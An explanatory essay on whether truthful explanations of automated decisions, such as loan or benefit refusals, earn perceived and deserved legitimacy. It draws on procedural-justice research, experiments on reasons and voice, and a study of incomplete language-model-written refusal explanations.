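# Why Truthful Explanations of AI Decisions Can Still Fail to Earn Legitimacy

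## What legitimacy, fair procedure and explanation mean

Lenders, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. These systems usually learn from records of past cases and turn a new person's details into a score, such as the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The affected person is the one the decision is about, as distinct from the staff who use the system. Laws in Europe and the United States entitle some affected people to reasons, and computer scientists working on "explainable AI" have built methods that generate them. A truthful explanation is a correct statement of how a decision came about. People who receive one sometimes still regard the decision as illegitimate, and psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists give different accounts of why. They disagree partly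 because the word "legitimate" has two senses.

### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

In its descriptive sense, legitimacy depends on what people believe. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way in the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that a regime is legitimate when its members have a certain faith in it, whether because it is old, because they admire its rulers or because they trust the legality of its rules. In its normative sense, legitimacy is a standard that an authority meets or fails regardless of what anyone believes. John Rawls, for instance, asked whether a state's coercive power is justified, and a state could fail that test even with its citizens' support.

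Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority or decision is proper and that they ought to accept it. An authority or decision has deserved legitimacy if it actually merits acceptance. People may accept a lender with charming staff and a rigged system, or distrust a scrupulous one. The political theorist David Beetham took a position between these two ideas of legitimacy. He argued that a power relationship is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people under it. On his account, an opinion poll would not be enough to establish whether a lender is legitimate, because one would also have to know what standards borrowers hold lenders to and whether this lender meets them.

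Psychologists mostly study perceived legitimacy. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as the property of an authority that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just, so that they feel they ought to defer to its decisions. This sense of duty is a different reason to obey from fear or convenience. Levi, Sachs and Tyler distinguish "value-based" legitimacy, a sense of obligation or willingness to obey, from "behavioral" legitimacy, the compliance that follows from it. A refused loan applicant has little choice but to comply, so her compliance is poor evidence of whether she thinks the decision was legitimate.

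Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the descriptive sense of legitimacy to AI systems and argues that good performance is not enough to secure it, because even a perfectly benevolent system could face a crisis of legitimacy if people did not recognise anyone's right to run it. Abiri's main examples are social media platforms, search engines and government agencies. A lender fits less well, since it claims no right to rule and a refused applicant can often try elsewhere, but it still exercises power over her prospects under rules she had no part in writing.

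Legitimacy also differs from legality, though people easily confuse the two. Weber counted trust in legality among the sources of legitimacy, and Abiri adds that published, stable and consistently applied rules help people see a decision as non-arbitrary. But a lender can obey every statute and still leave an applicant convinced, perhaps rightly, that its rule is bad.

Trust is a separate attitude, which *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) describes as confident expectations about what another party will say and do, and a willingness to be vulnerable to that party without being able to monitor it. Someone can trust a bank with her savings and still think it had no right to refuse her on these grounds.

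Legitimacy also differs from agreement with the outcome. An applicant may think that the lender misjudged her and still accept that the decision was the lender's to make. The two are hard to separate in practice. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) describe preparing three studies of how people react to algorithmic decisions. Early participants treated questions about fairness as a roundabout way of asking whether they agreed with the decision. The researchers therefore put a separate statement, "I agree with the decision", before the others, so that participants could express agreement or disagreement there instead of in their answers about fairness.

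### Four kinds of justice

Workplace psychologists have studied for decades why employees accept some decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal and resent others. They distinguish four kinds of justice, which Colquitt, Scott and colleagues used to organise results from 493 independent samples. Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of the outcome, especially whether people get what their contributions warrant. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the process, which depends on whether it is consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to the views of those it affects. Interpersonal justice concerns whether the decision-maker communicates with respect and propriety. Informational justice concerns whether explanations are truthful and adequate. Some papers, including *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026), combine the last two as "interactional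 justice".

Research on authority often uses three further terms that fit into this scheme. Voice, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker, belongs to procedural justice, as does neutrality, which means deciding by consistent rules and relevant facts, without bias. Respect, or treatment as a person of dignity and standing, belongs to interpersonal justice. Abiri, drawing on Tyler's research into procedural justice, groups voice, neutrality and respect, so "procedural justice" covers more there than it does for Colquitt and colleagues.

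All four definitions concern how fair something seems. Researchers commonly measure them by asking people to rate, from one to five, how closely an authority followed a given rule, so an authority that hides its bias well could score highly. Some of the questions also suit computer decisions poorly. Binns and colleagues dropped several standard ones, such as whether people had been able to express their views and feelings, partly because these questions made little sense to participants when a computer made the decision. Their ratings therefore cover outcomes, process and information, but not interpersonal justice.

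*Justice at the millennium*, a 2001 meta-analysis of 183 studies, found that the four kinds are moderately to highly related, but that each helps explain people's sense of fairness beyond what the others do. A good explanation may thus improve someone's opinion of the process, because it lets them assess it. It can also worsen that opinion if what they learn about the process is bad.

According to Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015), in *Adding the “In” to Justice*, informational justice rests on two rules, truthfulness and justification. A truthful explanation follows the first rule but may break the second. A justification gives reasons why a decision, or the use of a system, is right, whereas an account of how the system produced its output may contain no such reasons. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001) make the same distinction in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities,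 and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, observing that people who face a layoff or an incompetent boss want moral explanations as well as causal ones.

### One refusal, four true explanations

An invented case makes the gap easier to see. A woman applies to borrow £5,000 over four years. The lender's model searches its records for the 100 past borrowers who most resemble her in income, occupation, years in the same job, existing debts, late payments and length of loan. Of those 100, 20 defaulted, meaning that they stopped repaying, so the model puts her risk of default at 20%. The lender refuses anyone above 15%, and it refuses her. (Had the lender compared borrowers on other features, the model would have found a different hundred and perhaps a different risk, which philosophers know as the reference-class problem.)

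Binns and colleagues reviewed the technical and legal proposals for explaining such outputs and condensed them into four styles. The lender could write to the applicant in any of them:

- Input-influence explanation, a list of the factors that counted for and against her, with their weights: "The average risk among our borrowers is 10%. Your existing debts added 5 percentage points, the length of the loan 3, your late payment 2, your income 1 and your occupation 1. Your years in the same job took off 2."
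- Counterfactual explanation, which Binns and colleagues call "sensitivity", a statement of what would have had to differ for the outcome to change: "If your existing debts had been £3,000 instead of £6,000, your estimated risk would have been 14% and we would have granted the loan."
- Case-based explanation, which cites a similar past person and what happened to them: "A previous customer with almost the same income, debts and job borrowed £5,000 over four years and defaulted in the second year."
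- Demographic explanation, which gives outcome rates for groups to which she belongs: "Of our past borrowers in your income band, 16% defaulted. Of those who worked in hotels and restaurants, 17% did. The figure for all borrowers is 10%."

Even if all these statements are correct, the applicant cannot conclude that clearing her debts would take exactly five points off her risk. The input-influence letter looks complete because its weights add up to her 20%. But these weights divide the difference between her estimate and the average among the factors, and when two factors raise the risk mainly in combination, the method has to split their joint effect between them. She also does not learn why the lender considers her occupation. One participant in the laboratory study by Binns and colleagues understood every item in an explanation but not how the items made up the whole.

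The counterfactual letter is the most useful to an applicant who wants to try again, but she can easily read more into it than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that a higher balance would also work, and that the advice will still hold after she has spent two years saving. With a complicated model, neither assumption has to be true. The same problem arises with the £5,000 loan. If the applicant cut her debts to £1,000, the model would compare her with a new set of 100 borrowers, and the letter does not rule out that 16 of them defaulted. The letter also omits other routes to approval, such as a shorter loan.

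The case-based letter leaves out the 80 similar borrowers who repaid. The lender could have cited one of them just as truthfully, and the letter would have read like a reason to grant the loan. If the defaulters among the hundred are no more similar to her than the others, the closest case is four times as likely to have repaid as to have defaulted. Always citing the closest case would therefore often produce explanations that seem to contradict the decision.

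Neither figure in the demographic letter is 20%, and she can't derive 20% from them. The letter also appears to conflict with the input-influence letter, where her occupation added only one point, although hotel and restaurant workers defaulted seven points more often than borrowers in general. Both can be right if those workers also tended to have lower incomes and larger debts, because the input-influence letter would then count most of the difference under income and debts. The demographic letter also gives her nothing to act on, a complaint one participant made about demographic explanations.

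A truthful explanation can therefore be incomplete, and in practice it may also be inexact, because many methods only approximate the model. Binns and colleagues call the popular methods "pedagogical" because readers can learn something from them about how the model behaves, even though the methods don't represent its workings directly. Günther and colleagues cite results showing that lists of weights are informative only when the model is simple enough, and that the weights can be unstable when it is not. They propose a card that gives the limits within which an explanation holds. In an example built on old German credit records, the card includes a recommendation that an applicant save 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger sum as long as she does not open a checking account, but a new job or another dependant might invalidate it.

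Approximations can also build on one another. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a 2026 study of AI-written explanations, includes a sample letter, also drawn from German credit data, that refuses a loan because the applicant's estimated risk was 70% against a limit of 25%. It names the 48-month term as the strongest factor, since approved applicants had asked for about 18 months on average. The letter scored as fully faithful, with the correct value, direction and rank for each factor, and it also gave the correct predicted probability. But the factors came from SHAP, a widely used method for calculating such weights, so a letter that matches SHAP's list perfectly still misses whatever the list fails to capture about the model. The letter also doesn't explain why the limit was 25%.

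The £5,000 applicant is in a similar position with her lender's 15% limit. Cropanzano and colleagues describe Robert Folger's theory that people find a setback unjust when they conclude that things would have gone better under some alternative, that somebody could have acted differently, and that they should have. She would be better off with the loan. The lender could have given it to her, because it chose the 15% limit itself and a 20% limit would have let her through. Her four letters don't address whether it should have, so even if all four statements are true, she could still object to the limit itself.

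## The view that clear reasons for each decision are enough

One view is that the £5,000 applicant's lender only needs to write her a better letter, and can keep its model and its 15% limit. On this view, people who resent a refusal mostly do so because they got no reason or a vague one, and a clear reason that fits their own case would satisfy most of them. Banks and public agencies have an interest in this being true, since a few sentences cost less than an appeals panel. The view also has good experimental support, at least on how fair a decision seems.

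### What a reason can do

If the applicant reads only that the lender cannot offer her a loan, she cannot tell whether it applied a rule, mixed up her file with someone else's or held her address against her. Once the lender writes that it refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above 15%, some of those possibilities become less likely. The stated rule also constrains the lender a little, because if it lends to a man at 18% next week, she can ask why. Reasons are therefore evidence that a decision was not arbitrary, and they make it more awkward to decide arbitrarily later.

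People can also use reasons to check a decision. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, ran an experiment on credit decisions to test whether participants given different explanations could spot incorrect data and flaws in the algorithm's decision logic. The £5,000 applicant has a fair chance of catching bad data. According to her counterfactual letter, her debts are £6,000 and she would have got the loan if they had been £3,000. If she paid off half of them last month, she knows that she was refused because of an out-of-date record, and she knows what to send the lender. She would have much more trouble spotting faulty logic, such as a late payment that the model counts twice.

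Reasons may also matter as a sign of respect, since writing one takes effort and people may infer that the institution thought them worth that effort. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, customers who get no acceptable rationale tend to assume the worst, such as deliberate disrespect or blind prejudice.

These arguments lead to different predictions. Only specific reasons should help if people mainly want to check decisions, but almost any reason might help if they mainly want a sign that the authority took them seriously.

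### Three refusals and five kinds of letter

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of reasons on 4,250 people in Germany, selected to match the population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. They ran the study partly because people who think an automated procedure is unfair may not comply with it, even if it is more accurate than the old one, and officials who expect distrust may give up on a useful system.

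Each participant read about three people whose requests a public authority had turned down. An Afghan asylum seeker living in a reception centre in Cologne asked to move to one in Hamburg, where his sister lived. A mother who worked mainly from home wanted a bilingual daycare place for her three-year-old within walking distance. A graduate in business psychology applied for a master's degree in psychology.

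Participants then read the authority's letter to each of the three. For some participants, the letters ended "Yours sincerely, Meyer". For the others, the letters had no signature and carried a notice that the decision "was made completely automatically and without human involvement". The letters also came in five versions, giving no reason, an empty reason (which Henning and Langenbach call a placebo), an abstract rule, a causal reason or a counterfactual. A causal reason names the fact that led to the refusal under the rule. Each participant saw the same kind of reason and the same kind of decision-maker in all three cases.

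After each letter, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings into one index. The ratings had a correlation of 0.88, so participants barely distinguished fair outcomes from fair treatment, though the two are distinct in the theory of justice.

Refusals that gave no reason averaged about 3.2 on the index when signed and about 2.7 when automated. The table gives the gain from each kind of reason over a letter without one, averaged across the three cases, with example wording from the daycare letter.

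| Reason | What the daycare letter added | Gain, signed letter | Gain, automated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | The authority follows the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on capacity at the centres the parent chose | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Causal reason | The rule, and the fact that her chosen centres had no free place | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Counterfactual reason | The rule, and the possibility of an offer had she considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |

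Every kind of reason helped, but the causal and counterfactual letters, which applied the rule to the person's own case, helped most. The overall difference between those two was small enough to be due to chance. A gain of 1.22 points is a fifth of the scale's range, which is a lot for adding one rule and one sentence.

Individual reasons also raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of signed ones. Participants rated the signed letters higher throughout, but the gap was about 0.5 to 0.7 points without an individual reason, 0.17 with a causal reason and 0.21 with a counterfactual. When letters included individual reasons, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance in the refugee and university cases, but it remained in the daycare case, at 0.26 points for causal reasons and 0.36 for counterfactuals.

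Automated refusals that gave an individual reason averaged between 3.7 and 3.9 for perceived fairness, while refusals that an official signed after quoting only the general rule averaged about 3.6. If perceived fairness were the only concern, an agency would do at least as well by automating its decisions and explaining each one as by having staff sign standard letters. German authorities must normally give people reasons, but Henning and Langenbach point out that the Administrative Procedure Act makes exceptions for automated decisions, which gained the most from reasons in their experiment.

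According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published a version of the paper in 2026. In the abstract of a 2025 revision, Henning and Langenbach report the same number of participants and the same main conclusion, that individual reasons do more for automated decisions and close most of the gap.

### Visas, fraud checks and police advice

Other experiments on official explanations have mostly had similar results, though they measure trust more often than fairness. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) distinguished two properties that are often conflated as "transparency". An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can see it, and explainable if someone can tell them why it reached its result. The study's two scenarios were a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where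 they have a lot.

Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did. It increased trust in the human decision-maker as well as in the algorithm, which is good news for an agency whose staff work with such a system. But the effects were not robust across the two scenarios. This matters for the £5,000 loan, because no rule settles whether the applicant will default, so estimating it is more like suspecting someone of fraud than checking a visa form.

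Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the work in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* and again found that explanations raised trust. Unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they also found that accessibility mattered. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replication studies, lists the outcome as "mixed", although the finding that this view relies on was replicated.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) covers a third setting, policing, in two experiments, the second with 1,005 people. The second experiment used what the paper calls a directive explanation, meaning specific instructions for getting the service one wants. The paper concludes that explanations in any form increased trust, both in people's stated attitudes and in their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is a useful addition to Henning and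 Langenbach's study, which only collected ratings.

Explanations of a system in general have weaker effects. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six algorithmic systems in areas such as finance, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description of each system made people modestly more willing to let it decide. The change came mainly from warmer attitudes towards the systems and much less from different beliefs about them, and privacy worries persisted. The respondents were not trying to understand a refusal, so the modest effect does not contradict the German result. It does suggest that a bank cannot replace the reason in a refusal letter with a web page about how its model works.

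### Invented cases and tidy reasons

The refusals in the German experiment all happened to fictional people. A participant loses nothing by finding it fair that a fictional mother's chosen daycare centres are full, whereas a real mother would have to find someone else to look after her daughter. Parents rated the daycare refusal 0.15 points lower than people without children did, which hints that personal stakes matter. But participants who had experience of the procedures, either themselves or through someone close to them, gave higher ratings in all three cases, so closeness to a decision does not always make people harsher.

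The low ratings are a problem for the claim that reasons are enough. Even with individual reasons, refusals signed by a human official were rated only about 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, and automated ones slightly lower. Reasons moved participants from finding the refusals rather unfair to being about neutral. They nearly closed the gap between human and automated decisions, but a human official's refusal was not popular to begin with. Reasons, decision-maker, age, education and the other factors that Henning and Langenbach recorded together accounted for between 7% and 12% of the variation in ratings, depending on the case, so most of the differences between participants had other causes. Henning and Langenbach also did not ask participants whether the applicant ought to accept the decision, a question closer to the meaning of perceived legitimacy.

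The reasons were also much simpler than anything a lender's model produces. Henning and Langenbach wrote them by hand from plain rules and facts: the centres were full, and a sister does not count as close family for a transfer. A reader can follow each step, and the rule itself goes some way towards a justification, because the daycare letter includes its purpose, which is to give children care close to home. The £5,000 applicant gets no rule to explain why her occupation counted against her, and no purpose for such a rule. Henning and Langenbach write that it is an open question how reasons would perform where decisions are more complex, involve discretion or rely on correlations, a description that fits credit scoring well.

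Their university case suggests that a true reason can easily fail to convince people, even when the rules are plain. The abstract-rule letter gave the admission limit, a final grade of 2.10, and added that applicants needed a relevant degree. The vignette had already given the applicant's grade as 1.90, which is better than 2.10 because lower grades are better in Germany. Participants who read only the rule therefore saw an applicant rejected despite meeting the only numerical requirement in the letter. She was actually rejected for having too few credit points in biological psychology, which only the causal and counterfactual versions mentioned. In this case, the abstract rule raised ratings by just 0.17 points over giving no reason, while the empty reference to regulations raised them by 0.51. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the length of the university rule may have depressed the ratings,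 though they say their design cannot settle this, and it seems at least as likely that the letter made a correct refusal look like a mistake.

Participants did not simply reward counterfactual letters for practical help. In the refugee case, the letter said in effect that the man would have got his transfer if a wife or minor child had lived in Hamburg instead of his sister, which was no useful advice. Participants still rated it no lower than the causal letter, and slightly higher if anything. In the daycare case, the counterfactual letter at least pointed to something the mother could do, yet it scored clearly lower than the causal letter. Perhaps participants thought it rude to tell a woman who wanted a daycare centre within walking distance that she should have asked for one further away.

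### Reasons from a language model

An agency that took the German results seriously would want an individual reason in every letter, and language models can now draft plausible ones in any quantity. *Judge AI* (2026) compares one-paragraph rationales from a GPT model with those that judges gave in an earlier experiment on the same appeal, and finds the two about equally clear and sophisticated. The judges' rationales were not perfectly truthful either, since sympathy for one of the parties seemed to influence the judges but they avoided mentioning it.

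Some official reasoning already comes from AI tools. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a news report on an AI assistant for judges, describes a working paper in which roughly a fifth of the judges' prompts delegated substantial work, such as choosing the best decision or producing legal reasoning with little input from the judge. Henning and Langenbach compared a letter from an official with a letter from a machine. They did not test a letter signed by an official whose reasoning came from a language model, so their results don't show how people would rate one if they knew how it was written.

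Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, examined whether such reasons are useful to the people who receive them. The study tested the texts without having human readers rate them. One case is a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in, and either fact is enough to bar it under the housing department's rules. A language model given the rules and the application explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets below $100,000 and applies again, the authority will refuse it again because of the home.

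When an application is refused on several grounds, each consisting of one or more facts, the applicant has to remove every ground to be approved. Changing the facts in one ground is enough only if every other ground also depends on at least one of those facts. The family's assets and its home are unrelated, so it has to fix both. A letter that names only one is true, but following it would not reverse the refusal. Arunkumar V calls an explanation valid for recourse when some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without the applicant asking for something different.

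Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models across seven rule systems, which covered computer access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. Under the default instructions, 17,859 explanations of refusals with several reasons gave at least one true reason in full, but in 37% of those, the person would still have been refused after any change to the facts cited. The strongest commercial models did far better, citing enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. However, most of the runs with reasoning models fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons. Some of the shortfall came from the default instructions, which asked for only two to four sentences. When Arunkumar V asked the models to list every rule behind the refusal, all the open models with room to improve did better.

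This failure is hard to catch by checking whether the reasons are true. When Arunkumar V asked language models to judge whether each explanation's reasons were correct, they passed nearly every one. A strong judge did find the bad explanations when asked instead whether acting on them would work. A human applicant is likely to be in the weaker position, because she can confirm that her assets exceed the limit but has no cause to suspect a second ground.

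Better writing would not always help either. In the three benefit schemes, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons rested partly on facts that the applicant could not reasonably change, so no honest letter could offer a way to qualify. These shares count possible combinations of facts, and real applicants may be distributed quite differently. A truthful explanation can at most show such people that the authority applied its rules, and whether they then accept the refusal depends a good deal on what they think of the rules.

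A survey like the German one would probably miss this. The housing letter cites a rule, a fact and a regulation, much like the causal letters that participants liked best, but a participant who reads it once never sees the family's second refusal.

### Why an empty reason helps

The sentence about "applicable regulations" contains no fact about the applicant and no rule that anyone could apply to her. It still raised the ratings of automated refusals by 0.30 points and of signed ones by 0.39, and for signed refusals it did about as well as quoting the actual rule. If reasons worked only because people could check them, the sentence should have made no difference. Henning and Langenbach connect this effect to older research on "placebic" information, words that have the form of a reason without the content.

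A defender of reasons can reasonably reply that a public authority that refers to its regulations is claiming to have followed them, and that this claim has consequences in a country where courts can overturn unlawful decisions. Participants may have learned little from the sentence, but what they learned was relevant to whether the decision was arbitrary. For automated decisions, the gain from causal reasons was also about four times the gain from the empty one, so content mattered a great deal. Still, an agency could print the sentence about its regulations under an unlawful decision, so the gain from that sentence is no evidence that the decision deserved acceptance.

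The police experiments favour a different interpretation. Every form of explanation worked, so Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that trust may rise when people see a government making an effort to explain, "regardless of the nature of this explanation". The extra gain from individual reasons also fits this interpretation, because a letter that mentions the mother's own three daycare centres looks as if it was written by someone who read her application. If people respond to effort, language models complicate matters because they let a government appear to make an effort while making almost none. *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (Zhang and Nie, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that AI editing makes official messages clearer but may add markers of politeness while muting authentic emotion.

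The German data cannot distinguish between the two readings, because the letters that were easiest to check also looked the most attentive. But human review, like reasons, can narrow the gap between people and machines. In Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' (2026) experiments on court decisions, it eliminated the gap overall, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the algorithm's recommendation.

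## The view that people judge how they were treated

The £5,000 applicant never spoke to anybody at the lender. She filled in a form, a model compared her with 100 past borrowers, and a letter arrived. Even a complete letter would have come after the decision and given her no chance to answer. Psychologists who study procedural justice would expect her to resent this, because they think people judge an authority largely by how it treats them while it decides. People care whether it hears their side, applies the same rules to everyone and shows them respect.

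*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey court officials tried to clear a backlog of car accident claims in the 1980s. They sent claims worth up to $15,000 to a quick, informal arbitration hearing, whose result the parties could reject. Cases then took longer, and more of them ended in a hearing. Few had ever gone to trial, so arbitration mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. Both plaintiffs and defendants told researchers that being able to "tell my side of the story" mattered more to them than winning or saving money.

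### Control over the evidence

The research began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked which ways of settling a dispute people find fair. They classified procedures by who holds each of two kinds of control. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker considers, and decision control is direct influence over the result.

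| Procedure | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | Shared with a third party | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | A third party |
| Autocratic inquiry | A third party | A third party |

Thibaut and Walker had American students imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them. They left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that students would not just pick the system they knew. A strong majority called the adversarial procedure the fairest. According to MacCoun, later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, though people in Asian countries tend to split their support between the adversarial procedure and mediation. Many people seem more willing to give up the decision than their say in what the decision-maker hears.

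Thibaut and Walker thought the reason was instrumental. Someone who must leave a decision to another person can still improve her chances by presenting her own case, so process control is valuable as a route to a fair result. The lender in the £5,000 case holds both kinds of control. The applicant supplied the facts, but the lender chose the questions, and the form had no place for her to explain, for example, that she was in hospital when she made her one late payment.

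In their experiments with a fixed pool of facts, the adversarial format that the students preferred gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of those facts than a format in which a neutral third party gathered the evidence. The procedure people thought fairest therefore gave a worse picture of the case, which is a reason to distinguish perceived from deserved legitimacy even when a procedure looks admirable.

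### Treatment as a sign of standing

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different reason why procedures matter, first in their "group-value" model of 1988 and then in a "relational" model of authority in 1992. People gain much from belonging to groups such as a firm or a country, but they have to leave many decisions to others, who may neglect or exploit them. Members can seldom check directly whether the authorities mean well, so they look at how the authorities reach decisions. Besides producing a result, a procedure gives each person evidence about her relationship with the group.

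Lind and Tyler argued that people pay particular attention to whether the procedure is neutral, whether the authority is trustworthy, and whether the authority's conduct suggests that they have standing in the group. Earlier lists of what makes a procedure fair already included the first two. Lind and Tyler added standing, which they thought authorities convey by treating people politely and with dignity.

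If procedures matter as evidence about membership, they should matter most to people who care about the group. MacCoun cites studies that support this. Fair treatment has stronger effects on people who identify with the group, feel included in it or have a strong need to belong. It has weaker effects on members of minorities who identify strongly with their own group and only weakly with the wider society. A borrower probably does not see her lender as a group she belongs to, so the relational model would predict that courtesy from a bank matters less to her than courtesy from a court. However, she may take a refusal of credit as a judgement on her place in society, which would change the prediction.

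### Voice when nothing can change

The instrumental and relational accounts disagree about whether speaking has any value to a person once the decision is final. On the instrumental account it has none, but on the relational account it can still be a sign that she counts. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 1990).

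The researchers gave 179 undergraduates a task and set a goal for it. Some students could express their views before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Their mean ratings of procedural fairness were 3.70, 3.15 and 2.43 respectively. Speaking too late to affect the goal therefore raised ratings by 0.72 points over having no say, more than half of the 1.27-point gain from speaking beforehand. Giving some students information relevant to the task also raised perceived fairness, which fits the German findings on reasons.

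Students who spoke afterwards might still have felt that they had some influence, for instance over how the experimenter would treat them later. The researchers therefore ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the feeling of control. If voice worked only by making students feel in control, students who felt equally in control should have rated the procedure as equally fair, whether or not they had spoken. Feelings of control accounted for part of the gain from voice, but voice raised ratings beyond that, so both accounts seem to be partly right. The size of this additional effect is less certain, because an imprecise measure of control would also leave some of the gain unexplained. Similarly, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tests whether appeals and other safeguards have any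 value to applicants beyond fixing mistakes.

A chance to speak does not always help when it comes late or has no influence. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that participation conveys respect only if people experience it as meaningful. They cite a study by Avery and Quiñones in which speaking up lowered perceived fairness when people believed it would have little influence. An institution can also invite people to speak with no intention of listening, so any increase in acceptance from letting them speak may rest on deception.

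Van den Bos and van Prooijen found that having no voice made people feel most unjustly treated when they had come close to a better result. The lender's counterfactual letter makes a near miss vivid by telling the £5,000 applicant that £3,000 less debt would have got her the loan, and she had no chance to argue her case. Henning and Langenbach's participants rated counterfactual letters well on average, but they were reading about strangers, and none of the letters were compared with ones that came with a hearing.

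### Neutrality and respect

Neutrality is said to matter because most people cannot tell whether a particular result is correct, but they can often see whether the authority applied its rules evenly. If it did, they have some reason to expect fair results over time and to think that nobody singled them out. In studies by Tyler and others, even criminal defendants given long prison sentences were more satisfied, and thought better of the authorities, when they saw the decision-makers as honest and unbiased.

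In a study of injury claims in three American counties, perceived dignity accounted for more of the variation in litigants' satisfaction with the outcome than the length of the case or their own costs did. Sceptics find the role of respect the hardest part of the theory to believe, because politeness seems trivial next to a criminal sentence or a sum of money. MacCoun also describes a strip club owner in Los Angeles whose lawyer addressed the city council while its members, in Hawaiian shirts for a themed day, ignored him. The council ruled against the owner, and an appeal court then held that citizens had a right to courteous treatment. The lawyer was allowed to speak, but the members' conduct showed that it would make no difference.

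Heuer and colleagues found that whether respectful treatment seems fair depends on whether people think the recipient deserved it. So if a lender used the same warm phrases with a careful borrower and a fraudster, onlookers, at least, would not think it had treated both equally fairly.

Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans surveyed 996 workers who had been dismissed or laid off and asked whether they had filed a claim for wrongful termination. Filing correlated most strongly with how the employer had treated them when they lost their jobs, more than with the money they expected from the suit or their treatment over their whole time at the firm. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that poor treatment led to claims more than the reverse. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful dismissals would have saved employers $13,200 each.

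### Accepting an award

Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, so the best test of acceptance is a setting where people can actually refuse a decision. Compulsory arbitration in American federal courts is one such setting, because either party can reject the arbitrator's award and demand a trial.

Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and Park (1993) combined data on people in such cases in nine states. People's decisions to accept an award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure had been (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). Each coefficient shows, on a common scale, how strongly acceptance varied with one factor when the other was held fixed, so the result does not simply reflect people rating the procedure highly because they won. However, researchers did not assign people to fair and unfair hearings, so a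 good opinion of the courts in general could have led some people both to rate the hearing highly and to accept the award.

Other field data show a gap between attitudes and conduct. In a survey of Californians by Tyler and Huo (2002), trust in the authority and fair treatment predicted willingness to accept its decision with coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32, compared with 0.09 for the fairness of the outcome. For a direct measure of compliance, the coefficients fell to 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07, respectively. Tyler and Huo explained the gap by arguing that fear of force can also produce compliance.

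### Where process counts for less

People care about process, but not necessarily more than they care about results. MacCoun doubts that either matters more in general. The answer depends on what people are judging. In McFarlin and Sweeney's 1992 survey of bank employees, the fairness of outcomes better predicted satisfaction with pay, while the fairness of procedures better predicted commitment to the bank and opinions of supervisors. By analogy, a considerate process might improve the £5,000 applicant's opinion of her lender but leave her just as unhappy about the refusal.

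Process also matters less to people who are sure what the right answer is. Linda Skitka calls such convictions "moral mandates". In a study she did with Houston, the fairness of the trial affected how people rated the verdict when the case was ambiguous. When they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however well the court had conducted the trial. An applicant who knows she has never missed a rent payment may feel the same about an estimate that she is more likely than others to default. MacCoun is not fully persuaded, because litigants usually hold strong views about their own cases, yet both winners and losers still respond to fair process.

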